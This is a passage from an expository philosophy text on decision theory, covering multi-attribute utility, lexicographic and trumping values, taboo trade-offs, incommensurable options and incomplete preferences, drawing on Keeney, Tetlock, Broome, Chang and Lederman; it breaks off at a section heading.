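A decision theorist who treats utility only as a record of preferences makes no claim about reasons, so these objections do not count against the −100. It means only that the agent would choose as if she gave that weight to her own killings. Her choices could still conflict with this utility function, provided we settle what counts as an outcome before looking at them. If outcomes specify who kills whom and when, an agent with this function must shoot a skier who is innocent with a probability of 0.04 and must not shoot one who is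 innocent with a probability of 0.2, because the expected disutility rises from 4 to 20 while the number of lives saved stays at ten.

Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, thinks that even this modest use fails for some theories. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee, though not for the reasons that would move a just person. For Aristotle, the gangster does what a just person would do but does not act justly. On a common reading of Kant, he acts in accordance with duty but not as duty requires. If outcomes include only what people do, the restated theory cannot distinguish the gangster from an honest customer. If outcomes also include people's reasons, it can, but the best outcome is then simply the one in which somebody does the right thing for the right reasons. We can write a utility function over such outcomes, but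 we would need Aristotle's or Kant's theory to choose its numbers.

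## Several values on one scale

A utility function gives each outcome a single number, however many things the outcome contains. Some philosophers find this suspicious. People value friendship, knowledge, justice and pleasure for their own sake, and it is hard to name one thing they are all amounts of. If there is no such thing, the number may seem to measure nothing.

This worry runs together three claims:

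- *There is only one value.* Everything else matters only as a means to it or as a form of it. Philosophers call this view *value monism*, and its denial *pluralism*. Bentham's hedonism is monist, because on that view friendship is good only for the pleasure it brings.
- *There are many values, with definite rates of exchange between them.* Some amount of music, for instance, would exactly make up for the loss of a friend.
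- *There are many values, and one number records the overall ranking.* The number shows which outcome the agent prefers, all things considered.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports only the claim about the overall ranking. Its axioms concern only preferences between lotteries over whole outcomes, whatever makes those outcomes attractive. The agent in the fruit example might like strawberries for their taste and apples for their crunch. The utilities of 0.7 and 0.4 do not imply that both fruits contain some third thing that the agent values.

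The theorem does not even guarantee rates of exchange, as the example of the hiccups and the shark attack showed. Suppose Clara has f friends and goes to c concerts a year, and her utility function is

u = 100f + c/(c + 1)

No number of concerts would make up for losing a friend, because together they always add less than 1. But her first concert adds 0.5, so it is worth a 1 in 200 risk of losing one friend.

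Where people have rates of exchange between values, expected-utility theory does not supply them, and people with very different rates can satisfy its axioms. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) describes some people who would give up all the fish in a stream for a 1,000-megawatt power plant, and others who would not give up one per cent of the fish.

### Building the function from its parts

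In principle, we could place every outcome on Clara's scale by asking her about gambles, as with the fruit. But if she cared about five things and each could take ten levels, there would be 100,000 outcomes to place. The questions would also be hard to answer. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, point out that it is easy to choose between two computers that differ only in brand, and much harder if they also differ in speed, storage, screen size, memory and price.

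*Multi-attribute utility theory* deals with this problem by finding conditions under which a complicated utility function splits into simple ones. An *attribute* is a measure of how well an outcome does in one respect, such as the number of fish that a power station kills. The standard text is a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, which first circulated in manuscript as Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

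For two attributes, the simplest form is *additive*:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are separate utility functions for the two attributes, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and k₁ and k₂ are positive weights that add up to 1.

To find out whether the additive form fits someone, we can offer them two gambles. Suppose Dan cares about his health and about having work he loves. A fair coin decides between the columns:

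| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | Good health, work he loves | Poor health, dull work |
| One or the other | Good health, dull work | Poor health, work he loves |

Each gamble gives Dan a one-half chance of good health and a one-half chance of work he loves. If his utility function is additive, he must be indifferent between them. The reverse also holds. If he is indifferent, the gambles have equal expected utilities, so

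½u(both) + ½u(neither) = ½u(health only) + ½u(work only)

Setting u(neither) to 0 and doubling both sides gives u(both) = u(health only) + u(work only), the additive form. Panchal explains in the engineering lectures *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* that when the attributes have more than two levels, the person has to be indifferent in this way at every level of each attribute.

Harsanyi's argument relied on a pair of gambles with the same structure, with Ann and Bob in place of health and work. Ex ante Pareto required indifference between those gambles. The VNM axioms contain no such principle for one person's values, so Dan may prefer either gamble. He might see little use in good health if he hates every working day, or in work he loves if he is too ill to do it. He would then choose the gamble that gives him both or neither.

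*Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1971) showed that a weaker condition still leads to a simple formula. Suppose health and work now come in degrees. Health is *utility independent* of work if Dan's preferences between gambles over his health stay the same whatever work he has. Suppose each is utility independent of the other.

For each fixed kind of work, Dan's utilities for different levels of health form a scale. All these scales represent the same preferences between gambles, so they can differ only by positive affine transformations. Better work may stretch the health scale or shift it, but cannot bend it. Better health affects the work scale in the same limited way. Keeney wrote the utility function out from both points of view and set the two expressions equal. After some rearranging, one side depends only on health and the other only on work, so both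 sides must equal a constant. If we call the constant K, the function is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

This is the *multiplicative* form. The name fits because, when K is not 0, we can rewrite the formula as a product:

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁u₁)(1 + K·k₂u₂)

When K is 0, the extra term vanishes and the additive form is left.

Suppose that either good alone is worth 0.3 to Dan and both together are worth 1. Then k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, and K has to satisfy

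0.3 + 0.3 + K × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1

so K is 0.4/0.09, or about 4.44. The gamble on both goods or neither has an expected utility of 0.5, and the gamble on one or the other has an expected utility of only 0.3. The table compares this case with two others:

| Either good alone | K | Both or neither | One or the other | How the goods are related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.44 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Complements: each makes the other more valuable |
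| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No interaction |
| 0.7 | −0.82 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Substitutes: either makes the other less necessary |

The weights don't measure how important the goods are. In the first row, work that Dan loves adds 0.3 to his utility if he is ill but 0.7 if he is healthy, so we can't say that work makes up 30% of what he cares about. The weights also depend on the levels we choose as best and worst. If "poor health" meant a cold instead of a serious illness, the weight on health would probably be much smaller, even though Dan's values would be the same.

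Even the multiplicative form can fail. Dan might normally take £20,000 for certain over a coin toss between £50,000 and nothing, but sensibly choose the toss if he had an illness that only a £50,000 operation could cure. His preferences between gambles with money would then depend on his health, so money would not be utility independent of health and the formula would not apply. He could still satisfy the VNM axioms and have a utility function, but finding it would take more questions.

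Decision analysts have used these methods with real people. For his doctoral thesis, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance the risk of running short against the waste of blood that expired. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) reports that her preferences met the independence conditions and that the resulting function seemed to represent them reasonably well. The same survey describes a study by Yntema and Klem of twenty US Air Force pilots, who judged how safe it was to land depending on cloud height, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers built a utility function for each pilot and compared its predictions with the pilot's choices in forty pairs of situations. They considered the results satisfactory.

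These studies show that people can give usable answers about several attributes at once. They are weaker evidence about plural values, such as friendship and justice, because the attributes in each study served a single purpose. The pilots cared about cloud and fuel only as they affected safety, and the nurse's two aims both served to keep the hospital supplied with usable blood.

### Values that trump others

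Clara would not swap a friend for any number of concerts, but she would accept a small risk of losing a friend to go to a concert. For somebody else, friendship might *trump* music, meaning that no concert would justify even the smallest risk to a friendship. The absolute duties in the previous section were supposed to trump other considerations in this way.

An agent with such a value violates the continuity axiom. Consider three outcomes:

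- A: keeping a friend and going to a concert
- B: keeping the friend and missing the concert
- C: losing the friend

The agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some probability p below 1 at which the agent prefers the gamble pA + (1 − p)C to B. But for this agent, any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, even if p is 0.999999. So the agent has no VNM utility function.

In *VNM expected utility theory*, Critch regards continuity as the least convincing axiom. Taken literally, it implies that a person may prefer green socks to red ones only if they would give up some tiny chance of immortality to get the green pair. Critch does not think rationality requires this.

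However, a preference that fits an ordinary utility function can easily be mistaken for trumping. Critch quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that he loves life "without limit or upper bound", and suggests that immortality may trump finite life for him. Yudkowsky would choose an 80% chance of living forever, plus a 0.0001% chance of an enormously long life, over an 80.0001% chance of living any finite number of years. This choice also fits an ordinary utility function. If living forever has a utility of 1 and no finite life has a utility above 0.5, the first option is worth at least 0.8 and the second at most about 0.4. We could conclude that immortality trumps finite life for him only if he refused to give up even the smallest chance of it for a longer finite life.

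Trumping also causes a problem even when there is no risk. A *lexicographic* order ranks outcomes by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties, as a dictionary does with the letters of words. If there are only ten levels of friendship and ten of music, numbered from 0 to 9, we can represent this order by multiplying the friendship level by ten and adding the music level. But if the more important value varies continuously, no assignment of real numbers can represent the order. The economist Gérard Debreu made this example famous in 1954.

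Dean gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose the first good can come in any real amount and the second in amounts of 1 or 2. Assume a utility function exists.

1. For any amount a of the first good, (a, 2) is better than (a, 1). There is therefore a gap on the number line between u(a, 1) and u(a, 2).
2. If b is larger than a, then (b, 1) is better than (a, 2), because the first good takes priority. So the gap for b lies entirely above the gap for a, and no two gaps overlap.
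3. Every gap contains at least one fraction. We can therefore pick a different fraction for every real number.
4. This is impossible, because we can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list but cannot do the same with the real numbers.

If friendship always takes priority over music and both vary continuously, no single real-valued scale can represent the ranking, because each level of friendship would need its own interval and the number line cannot hold uncountably many separate intervals. Continuity is a separate problem that arises with only three outcomes. With ten levels of each good, multiplying the friendship level by ten and adding the music level ranks certain outcomes correctly, but an agent who maximised the expected value of that number would sometimes risk friendship for music.

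Both problems disappear if we give each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. In 1952, Melvin Hausner worked out a version of expected utility theory without continuity, in a paper for the RAND Corporation. An agent who satisfies Hausner's axioms calculates an expected utility for each item on the list, then compares the lists lexicographically. Peter Fishburn later gave a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971). Suppose that friendship comes first and music second, and three options have these expected utilities:

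| Option | Friendship | Music |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 5 |
| Q | 0.90 | 7 |
| R | 0.91 | 0 |

Q is better than P because they tie on friendship and Q has more music. R is better than both because it has slightly more friendship. Rizza discusses another way to represent such an order, which still gives each outcome a single number but takes it from a number system that includes infinitesimals. Music would then count for an infinitely small fraction of what friendship does.

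So trumping values are mathematically sound, but the lower values hardly ever affect what the agent does. Almost every choice makes some difference to the probability of keeping one's friends. Going to a concert means a journey with a tiny risk of a fatal accident, and an evening that one could have spent on the phone to a friend. If the two options differ by even one in a billion in that probability, the difference decides the choice, regardless of the music. When the options *seem* to tie, Critch notes, the agent should usually keep thinking until a difference appears. The best exception Critch can find is someone bidding on two pairs of socks in online auctions that are about to close, who has no time to work out which colour is better for their chances of immortality.

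A person who gave friendship absolute priority over music, knowledge and comfort would therefore live almost exactly like someone who valued only friendship, which is a strange result for a pluralist. Giving friendship priority only until one has enough of it does not solve the problem, because nearly every choice also affects the probability of having enough.

The agent might decide to ignore very small differences. Suppose it treats any two options as tied on friendship if they differ by less than 0.001:

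| Option | Friendship | Music |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9000 | 0 |
| T | 0.8994 | 1 |
| U | 0.8988 | 2 |

S and T differ by only 0.0006 on friendship, so the agent prefers T for the music. By the same reasoning, it prefers U to T. But S and U differ by 0.0012, so it prefers S to U. Its preferences are now circular, and someone could use a money pump on it. The agent can avoid this by giving friendship a very large finite weight, but then friendship no longer trumps music, and a VNM utility function can represent its preferences.

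### Trade-offs that people refuse to consider

Many people would think it wrong even to ask how much risk to a friend a concert is worth. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call a value *sacred* if a community treats it as infinitely important and forbids comparing it with ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against something like money, and a *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other.

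In one of their experiments, 228 participants read about Robert, who runs health care management at a hospital. In the taboo versions of the story, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries. In the tragic versions, only one liver was available, and he had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. The story also varied in what Robert chose, and in whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it difficult and took a long time. Each participant read one of the eight versions. The researchers combined participants' ratings of the decision into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

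| Average outrage | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: Johnny or the money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic: Johnny or another child | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Agonising made participants think better of Robert when he was choosing between two children, but worse of him when he was choosing between a child and a budget. In these taboo versions, they were much angrier when he kept the money (5.41) than when he saved Johnny (2.45). Their anger was lowest when he saved Johnny without hesitation (1.51), and higher when he saved him after long thought (about 3.4).

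Tetlock and colleagues explain this with *constitutive incommensurability*, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz and the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Part of being someone's friend or parent is refusing to put a price on them, so a person who starts calculating the price has already failed in the role.

Expected utility theory can accommodate this refusal because it does not require anyone to calculate. A parent may save a child without deliberating and still satisfy every axiom. If weighing a friend against money is itself a betrayal, we can also treat the betrayal as part of the outcome. The refusal is a bigger problem for an analyst who wants to measure people's utilities, because doing so means asking them to make the comparisons they find offensive.

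The experiment also does not show that the participants give life absolute priority over money. They were judging Robert and spending nothing of their own, and a hospital that put survival first would have to spend its whole budget on ever smaller reductions in the risk of death. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people's choices may not match what they say about infinite value. In a later article, *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with taboo trade-offs once somebody has redescribed them as routine or tragic. If the value really had infinite weight, a change of wording should not be enough to make people accept the trade-off.

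Other psychologists think that people are quite good at weighing moral values. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, propose that natural selection gave us a mental system for this purpose. Our ancestors often could not fulfil all their duties, and a compromise would often have served them better than fulfilling one duty completely and neglecting another. On this view, people do balance sacred values against each other, even if they dislike seeing one weighed against money.

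### Loss and regret

Suppose a mother misses her daughter's first concert to sit with a dying friend, and is sure she chose rightly. Giving the evening with her friend a utility of 0.8 and the concert a utility of 0.7 would record her preference correctly. But it would make the choice look like one between £80 and £70. Someone who takes the £80 has no reason to regret giving up the £70, since £80 buys everything £70 would have bought. The mother has a reason to regret missing the concert, because nothing about the evening with her friend made up for it.

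Several philosophers have built arguments on cases like this. Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that when two moral demands conflict, acting on the weightier one does not cancel the other. Even if Agamemnon believed he had to sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail, it would be monstrous of him to feel he had nothing to regret. Michael Stocker, in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), used such conflicts to defend pluralism. If there were only one value, he thought, the better option would contain more of it, and regret about giving up the worse option would make little sense. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that goods differ in how we should value them as well as how much. We love our friends, respect strangers and use tools, and a scale that runs only from less to more leaves these differences out.

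A hedonist can partly answer Stocker. Someone who chooses a swim over a good dinner may still be sorry to miss the dinner, even if pleasure is all that matters in either, because the two pleasures feel different. The mother's regret is harder to explain this way. She is sorry that she let her daughter down, which has little to do with her own pleasure.

If Stocker is right, value monism is false, but expected utility theory is unaffected. A utility function represents which option the mother prefers and how strongly, as measured by the gambles she would accept. It isn't meant to explain what she lost. The description of the outcomes still includes the concert and the friend, and an analyst using Keeney and Raiffa's method lists them as separate attributes before combining them, so the list shows what she gave up.

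The criticism does apply to people who keep only the total and discard the list of values behind it. If a government report gives only a dam's net benefit, 0.1, readers cannot tell that the dam will flood a village, so they will not ask what the villagers are owed. Williams thought that a demand we have overridden can still leave us with something to do, such as apologising or making amends. A utility function can rank "missed the concert and apologised" above "missed the concert and said nothing", but only if someone has noticed that the apology matters and included it in the outcomes.

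Anderson's argument may also imply that some goods cannot be ranked against each other. If love, respect and use are such different ways of valuing things, we may sometimes be unable to say which of two goods matters more overall, or that they matter equally. In those cases, a single number cannot represent a complete ranking because there isn't one.

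## Values that cannot be ranked against each other

Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes a choice between becoming a lawyer, which offers financial security and holidays in Majorca, and becoming a philosopher, which offers intellectual satisfaction and lazy mornings. Suppose someone has thought about this choice for months and doesn't prefer either career. We might conclude that they find the two equally attractive.

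To test this, add £500 a year to the lawyer's salary. Someone who was exactly indifferent would now choose law, because even a tiny improvement breaks a tie. But most people who are torn between two careers would still be torn. Let A be the career in law, A+ the same career with the bonus, and B the career in philosophy. The *small-improvement argument* then runs:

1. The person does not prefer A to B, or B to A.
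2. They prefer A+ to A.
3. They do not prefer A+ to B.
4. If they were indifferent between A and B, they would prefer A+ to B, because they prefer A+ to A.
5. So they are not indifferent between A and B.

This person neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them, which is called a *preference gap*. Their preferences therefore violate completeness, which requires that A ≿ B or B ≿ A for any options A and B.

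According to Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, economists and philosophers have discussed arguments of this kind about preferences since the 1950s. In 1986 Joseph Raz applied the same test to value. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz thought the mark of such a pair was that one option can be improved slightly without becoming better than the other. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) gives the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. If Mozart had lived long enough to write another Requiem and a couple of operas, he would have been a slightly better artist than he was, but he would not necessarily have been a better artist than Michelangelo.

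Incommensurable options are different from values that trump others, because a large enough improvement to one of them usually settles the choice. For example, somebody torn between law and philosophy would probably choose law if it paid an extra million a year.

### What might explain the gap

The simplest explanation is that one career is better and we can't tell which. If we are unsure by thousands of pounds how the careers compare, another £500 will hardly change our minds. Andersson and Herlitz reply that more study or expert advice would not tell us whether music is a higher art than sculpture. But this shows only that our ignorance would be hard to remedy.

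Raz thought that incommensurable options are *incomparable*, so no comparison of their overall value is true. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". A terrible novelist is worse than a great poet, so we can compare them. The novelist could improve by small steps, each in a single respect, until they are a great novelist. Chang finds it implausible that one such step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She concludes that the great novelist and the great poet are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equal.

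Several philosophers have questioned this argument. It resembles the reasoning that losing one hair never makes a person bald, which would prove that nobody is bald.

Broome thinks that when two options seem impossible to rank, the reason is always that "better" is vague. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Leaving is better if the journey is easy, and staying is better if it is nearly hopeless. In between, Broome thinks, "better" is vague in the way that "red" is vague for colours between red and orange. He assumes that a vague word has many acceptable *sharpenings*, or ways of making it precise, and that a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. For a moderately dangerous journey, leaving is better on some sharpenings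 and staying is better on others, so neither is definitely better.

If Broome is right, the small-improvement argument fails. Rabinowicz points out that it may be indeterminate both whether A and B are equally good and whether A+ is better than B, even though one of the three ordinary relations definitely holds between A and B.

Broome once supported his view with a *collapsing principle*. If B is definitely not better than A, and A is at least a borderline case of being better than B, then A is definitely better than B. If this is right, vagueness and genuine incommensurability cannot both occur. But Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, because of an example from Luke Elson. Elson prefers to take holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not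 a better destination than France, and France is a borderline case of being better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies the opposite, that France is definitely not large.

Broome still thinks that vagueness explains one feature of hard choices better than rival accounts do. As the student's journey gets safer, the case for leaving gradually gets stronger. Vagueness can explain this because leaving becomes better on more and more sharpenings. It is harder to explain what changes between one version of the journey and a slightly safer one if both are simply incommensurable with staying.

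Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that we can resolve vagueness by stipulation. If we decide that "bald" means having fewer than 10,000 hairs, nothing is left to settle about a man with 9,000. But if the student stipulates that "better" favours staying, something about his choice remains unresolved. This seems right about how such choices feel, but a defender of vagueness can say that we care more about where somebody draws the line for "better" than for "bald" because more depends on it.

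| Explanation | How the two careers compare | Is the ranking by goodness complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but we don't know which | Yes |
| Vagueness | One is better or they are equal, but it is indeterminate which | It can be, on every sharpening of "better" |
| Incomparability | They do not compare | No |
| Parity | They compare in a fourth way | No |

This leaves open whether a *person's* preferences should be complete. On Rabinowicz's account, one option is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may prefer either. So someone could prefer a career in law to one in philosophy without making a mistake, even if the two are on a par. But someone who forms no preference at all needs a different kind of decision theory.

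### A set of utility functions

No single utility function fits the person who is torn between careers. If u(A) were higher than u(B), they would prefer law, and if it were lower, they would prefer philosophy. If the two were equal, u(A+) would be higher than u(B), and they would prefer law with the bonus. They have none of these preferences. This argument doesn't involve gambles, so the problem would remain even if we only wanted the numbers to rank outcomes that are certain.

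Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who cannot rank some options against each other. In a passage that Lederman (2023) quotes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought the other axioms also misdescribe real people, but that completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal.

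Later economists replaced the single function with a set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that an agent who satisfies the standard axioms apart from completeness has a *multi-utility representation*. This is a set U of utility functions such that

A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every function u in U

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, note that the continuity axiom has to be slightly stronger than usual, and that the agent's preferences are complete exactly when one function is enough to represent them.

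For example, suppose two functions represent the person choosing a career. One gives more weight to money and the other to intellectual satisfaction:

| Career | Money-minded function | Satisfaction-minded function |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Law | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Law with a small bonus | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Law with an enormous bonus | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The two functions rank law and philosophy differently, so the person has no preference between them. The rankings still differ when the small bonus is added to law. Both functions rank law with the enormous bonus above philosophy, so the person prefers law with that bonus.

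A set of utility functions works partly for a geometrical reason. Moving from one lottery to another shifts probability from some outcomes to others. By independence, whether such a shift is an improvement depends only on which outcomes gain and lose probability and in what proportions, not on the starting lottery. Each utility function draws a boundary between the shifts that raise its expected value and those that lower it. One boundary is enough if the agent can judge every shift. An agent with preference gaps counts fewer shifts as improvements, and we need several functions to identify them, each excluding some shifts that the others allow.

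The set does not have to describe anything in the agent's mind. If Broome is right, we can think of each function as one way of making "better" precise. On Raz's view, no function in the set would accurately describe how good the careers are, and only the comparisons on which all the functions agree would be true.

### Marbles and matchsticks

In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), Lederman shows that preference gaps cause problems when choices involve risk. Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves both, for very different reasons. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But if we offer her four matchsticks for two marbles, she cannot decide, and she still cannot if we offer five.

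We can represent Mira with the functions

u = α·(matchsticks gained) + (1 − α)·(marbles gained)

for every α from 0.2 to 0.8. Losses count as negative gains. In the *Hard Game*, we toss a fair coin. On heads, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks.

| Option | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what she has | 0 | 0 | 0 |
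| Gain 4 matchsticks, lose 2 marbles | −0.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Lose 2 matchsticks, gain 4 marbles | 2.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Hard Game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each trade is an improvement on some of Mira's functions but not on others, so she does not prefer either trade to keeping what she has. But the game is worth exactly 1 on every function, because on average it brings her one extra matchstick and one extra marble. She therefore prefers playing the game to keeping what she has, even though she does not prefer either of its prizes to keeping what she has.

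Lederman finds this bizarre. If we offer Mira a choice between the two trades and keeping what she has, she has no preference among the three. But if we then offer to toss a coin between the two trades, she is eager to accept. Lederman stipulates that she neither enjoys gambling nor hates making decisions, either of which would explain her eagerness.

The preference violates a principle that Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. For agents with complete preferences, this is almost impossible to deny, because it means only that if every prize in one lottery is at least as good as every prize in another, the first lottery is at least as good as the second.

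We might blame the set of utility functions, but Lederman derives the same preference without it. The derivation assumes that Mira cares only about the average when a gamble involves just one kind of object. It starts with a roll of a four-sided die:

| Die | Original roll | Improved roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 matchsticks | 4 matchsticks |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, 4 marbles |
| 3 | 4 marbles | 4 marbles |
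| 4 | −4 marbles | 4 matchsticks, −4 marbles |

1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and tossing a coin to gain or lose four matchsticks. The same is true of four marbles. The original roll is an equal mixture of these two tosses, so by independence she is indifferent between it and keeping what she has.
2. The improved roll adds four marbles to one result and four matchsticks to another. Mira therefore prefers it to the original roll, and so to what she has.
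3. Results 2 and 3 of the improved roll both bring four marbles and differ only in matchsticks. On average, they bring four marbles and cost two matchsticks. Results 1 and 4 both bring four matchsticks, and on average they cost two marbles.
4. By independence, we can replace each pair of results with its average. This turns the improved roll into the Hard Game, so Mira prefers the Hard Game to what she has.

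Independence therefore conflicts with Negative Dominance for anyone with gaps like Mira's.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give up Negative Dominance. They describe a choice between a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday and a coin toss between two other jobs, one offering $100,000 with 55 days and the other $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first job against either of the others. But the toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, less than the first job offers in both respects, so it seems reasonable to prefer the first job. In their view, Negative Dominance depends on how whole packages rank, when we should care about the money and holidays that make them attractive.

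A defender of Negative Dominance can answer that Mira will get one of the two trades, not their average, and that she prefers neither trade to keeping what she has. This answer is weaker if she can play repeatedly. With enough marbles and matchsticks to cover early losses, she would have about a 99.9% chance of ending a hundred games with more of both. Yet if Negative Dominance is true, she should not prefer playing any one of those games to sitting it out.

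The other option is to give up independence. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with a fairly strong alternative theory, under which Mira judges a game by its average prize whenever she can rank all its prizes. She therefore welcomes a coin toss between gaining four of each object and losing two of each, which has the same average as the Hard Game. She need not welcome the Hard Game, because she cannot rank its prizes. But Lederman wants to know why independence fails here. The usual reason for rejecting it is that people who make Allais's choices are cautious about risk, which doesn't apply to Mira because she isn't.

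Broome's explanation of hard choices makes Mira's preference less strange. If each value of α is a sharpening of "better for Mira", then on every sharpening the game is better than keeping what she has, and so is at least one of the two trades. But neither trade is better on every sharpening, so only the game is definitely better. Lederman considers this the most promising way to explain the preference, but anyone who thinks, like Raz, that the options are truly incomparable cannot use it.

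The puzzle also affects people who accept ex ante Pareto but doubt that we can compare different people's welfare. Suppose the two numbers are changes in welfare for Ann and Bob instead of matchsticks and marbles. If we can't compare a gain of 4 for Ann with a loss of 2 for Bob, neither result of the toss is better than leaving things alone. But the toss gives each an expected gain of 1, so it is better by ex ante Pareto. Anyone who holds both views must therefore reject Negative Dominance for overall goodness. Lederman thinks rejecting it is easier to accept here than in Mira's case because Ann and Bob, unlike marbles, have interests of their own.

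### Two closed boxes

An older puzzle about preference gaps depends on which prize goes with which result of a coin toss. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes gaps that remain when either option is slightly improved, and Doody uses two holidays to illustrate the problem they cause. You have no preference between a skiing trip and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either would not change that. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which holiday voucher goes in which of two boxes, then adds $20 to the larger box. You can't see inside either box.

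| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box with the $20 | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Larger box without the $20 | Skiing | Beach |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

It seems obvious that you should take the larger box, since both boxes give you an equal chance of each holiday and only the larger one also contains $20. But if you knew how the coin had landed, you would have no preference between the boxes. On heads, you would be choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and on tails, between the beach with $20 and skiing. The puzzle is why you should prefer the larger box when you don't know the result, if you would have no preference whichever result you learned.

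Doody shows that four plausible principles cannot all be true if people may have such gaps:

- *Neutrality*: you should be indifferent between two options that give you the same chances of the same prizes.
- *Strict Dominance*: you should prefer an option if you prefer its prize however things turn out.
- *Sensitivity to Sweetening*: when you are indifferent between two options, anything you prefer to one of them you should also prefer to the other.
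- *Never Worse*: if there is no result on which you prefer what X gives you to what Y gives you, you are not required to prefer X to Y.

Neutrality implies that you should be indifferent between the regular box and the larger box without the $20. Strict Dominance implies that you should prefer the larger box with the $20 to the larger box alone. Given these two preferences, Sensitivity to Sweetening implies that you must prefer the larger box with the $20 to the regular box, but Never Worse implies that you don't have to.

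Anyone who uses a set of utility functions has to reject Never Worse. Before we add the $20, the boxes have equal expected utility on every function, so adding it to one makes that box better. Hare cautiously agrees. Miriam Schoenfield defends a principle similar to Never Worse, as do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Schoenfield objects that a theory that requires you to take the $20 goes beyond what we care about, which is getting something of greater value.

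The appeal to what you would think if you knew the result resembles the egalitarian case against ex ante Pareto. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a simpler example. One ticket pays a better prize on heads and a worse one on tails, and another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between the tickets now, even though you know you won't be once the coin lands. So we can't always adopt the attitude we know we would have with full information, and defenders of Never Worse need to explain why we may do so when that attitude is a lack of preference.

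Lederman has a more damaging objection. Consider two games that Mira might play:

| Game | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Only matchsticks | Lose 4 matchsticks | Gain 4 matchsticks |
| Only marbles | Lose 2 marbles | Gain 4 marbles |

For Mira, the matchstick game is exactly as good as nothing and the marble game is exactly as good as a free marble, so she should prefer the marble game. But on heads, the marble game leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than the matchstick game would. On tails, it leaves her with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks. She has no preference between the two games' results in either case, so Never Worse implies that she need not prefer the marble game. A defender of Never Worse must therefore give up the usual way of evaluating even gambles that involve only one kind of object.

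The boxes and the Hard Game are separate problems. If you swap the prizes in the regular box between heads and tails, the larger box with the $20 becomes better on both results. No rearrangement of the Hard Game makes either of its prizes better than what Mira already has. Someone can therefore insist on taking the $20 and still allow Mira to refuse the game:

| Position | Must you prefer the box with $20? | Must Mira prefer the Hard Game? | Principles it gives up |
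|---|---|---|---|
| A set of utility functions | Yes | Yes | Never Worse, Negative Dominance |
| Lederman's alternative theory | Yes | No | Never Worse, independence |
| Never Worse | No | No | Neutrality, independence |

### Doody's stronger result

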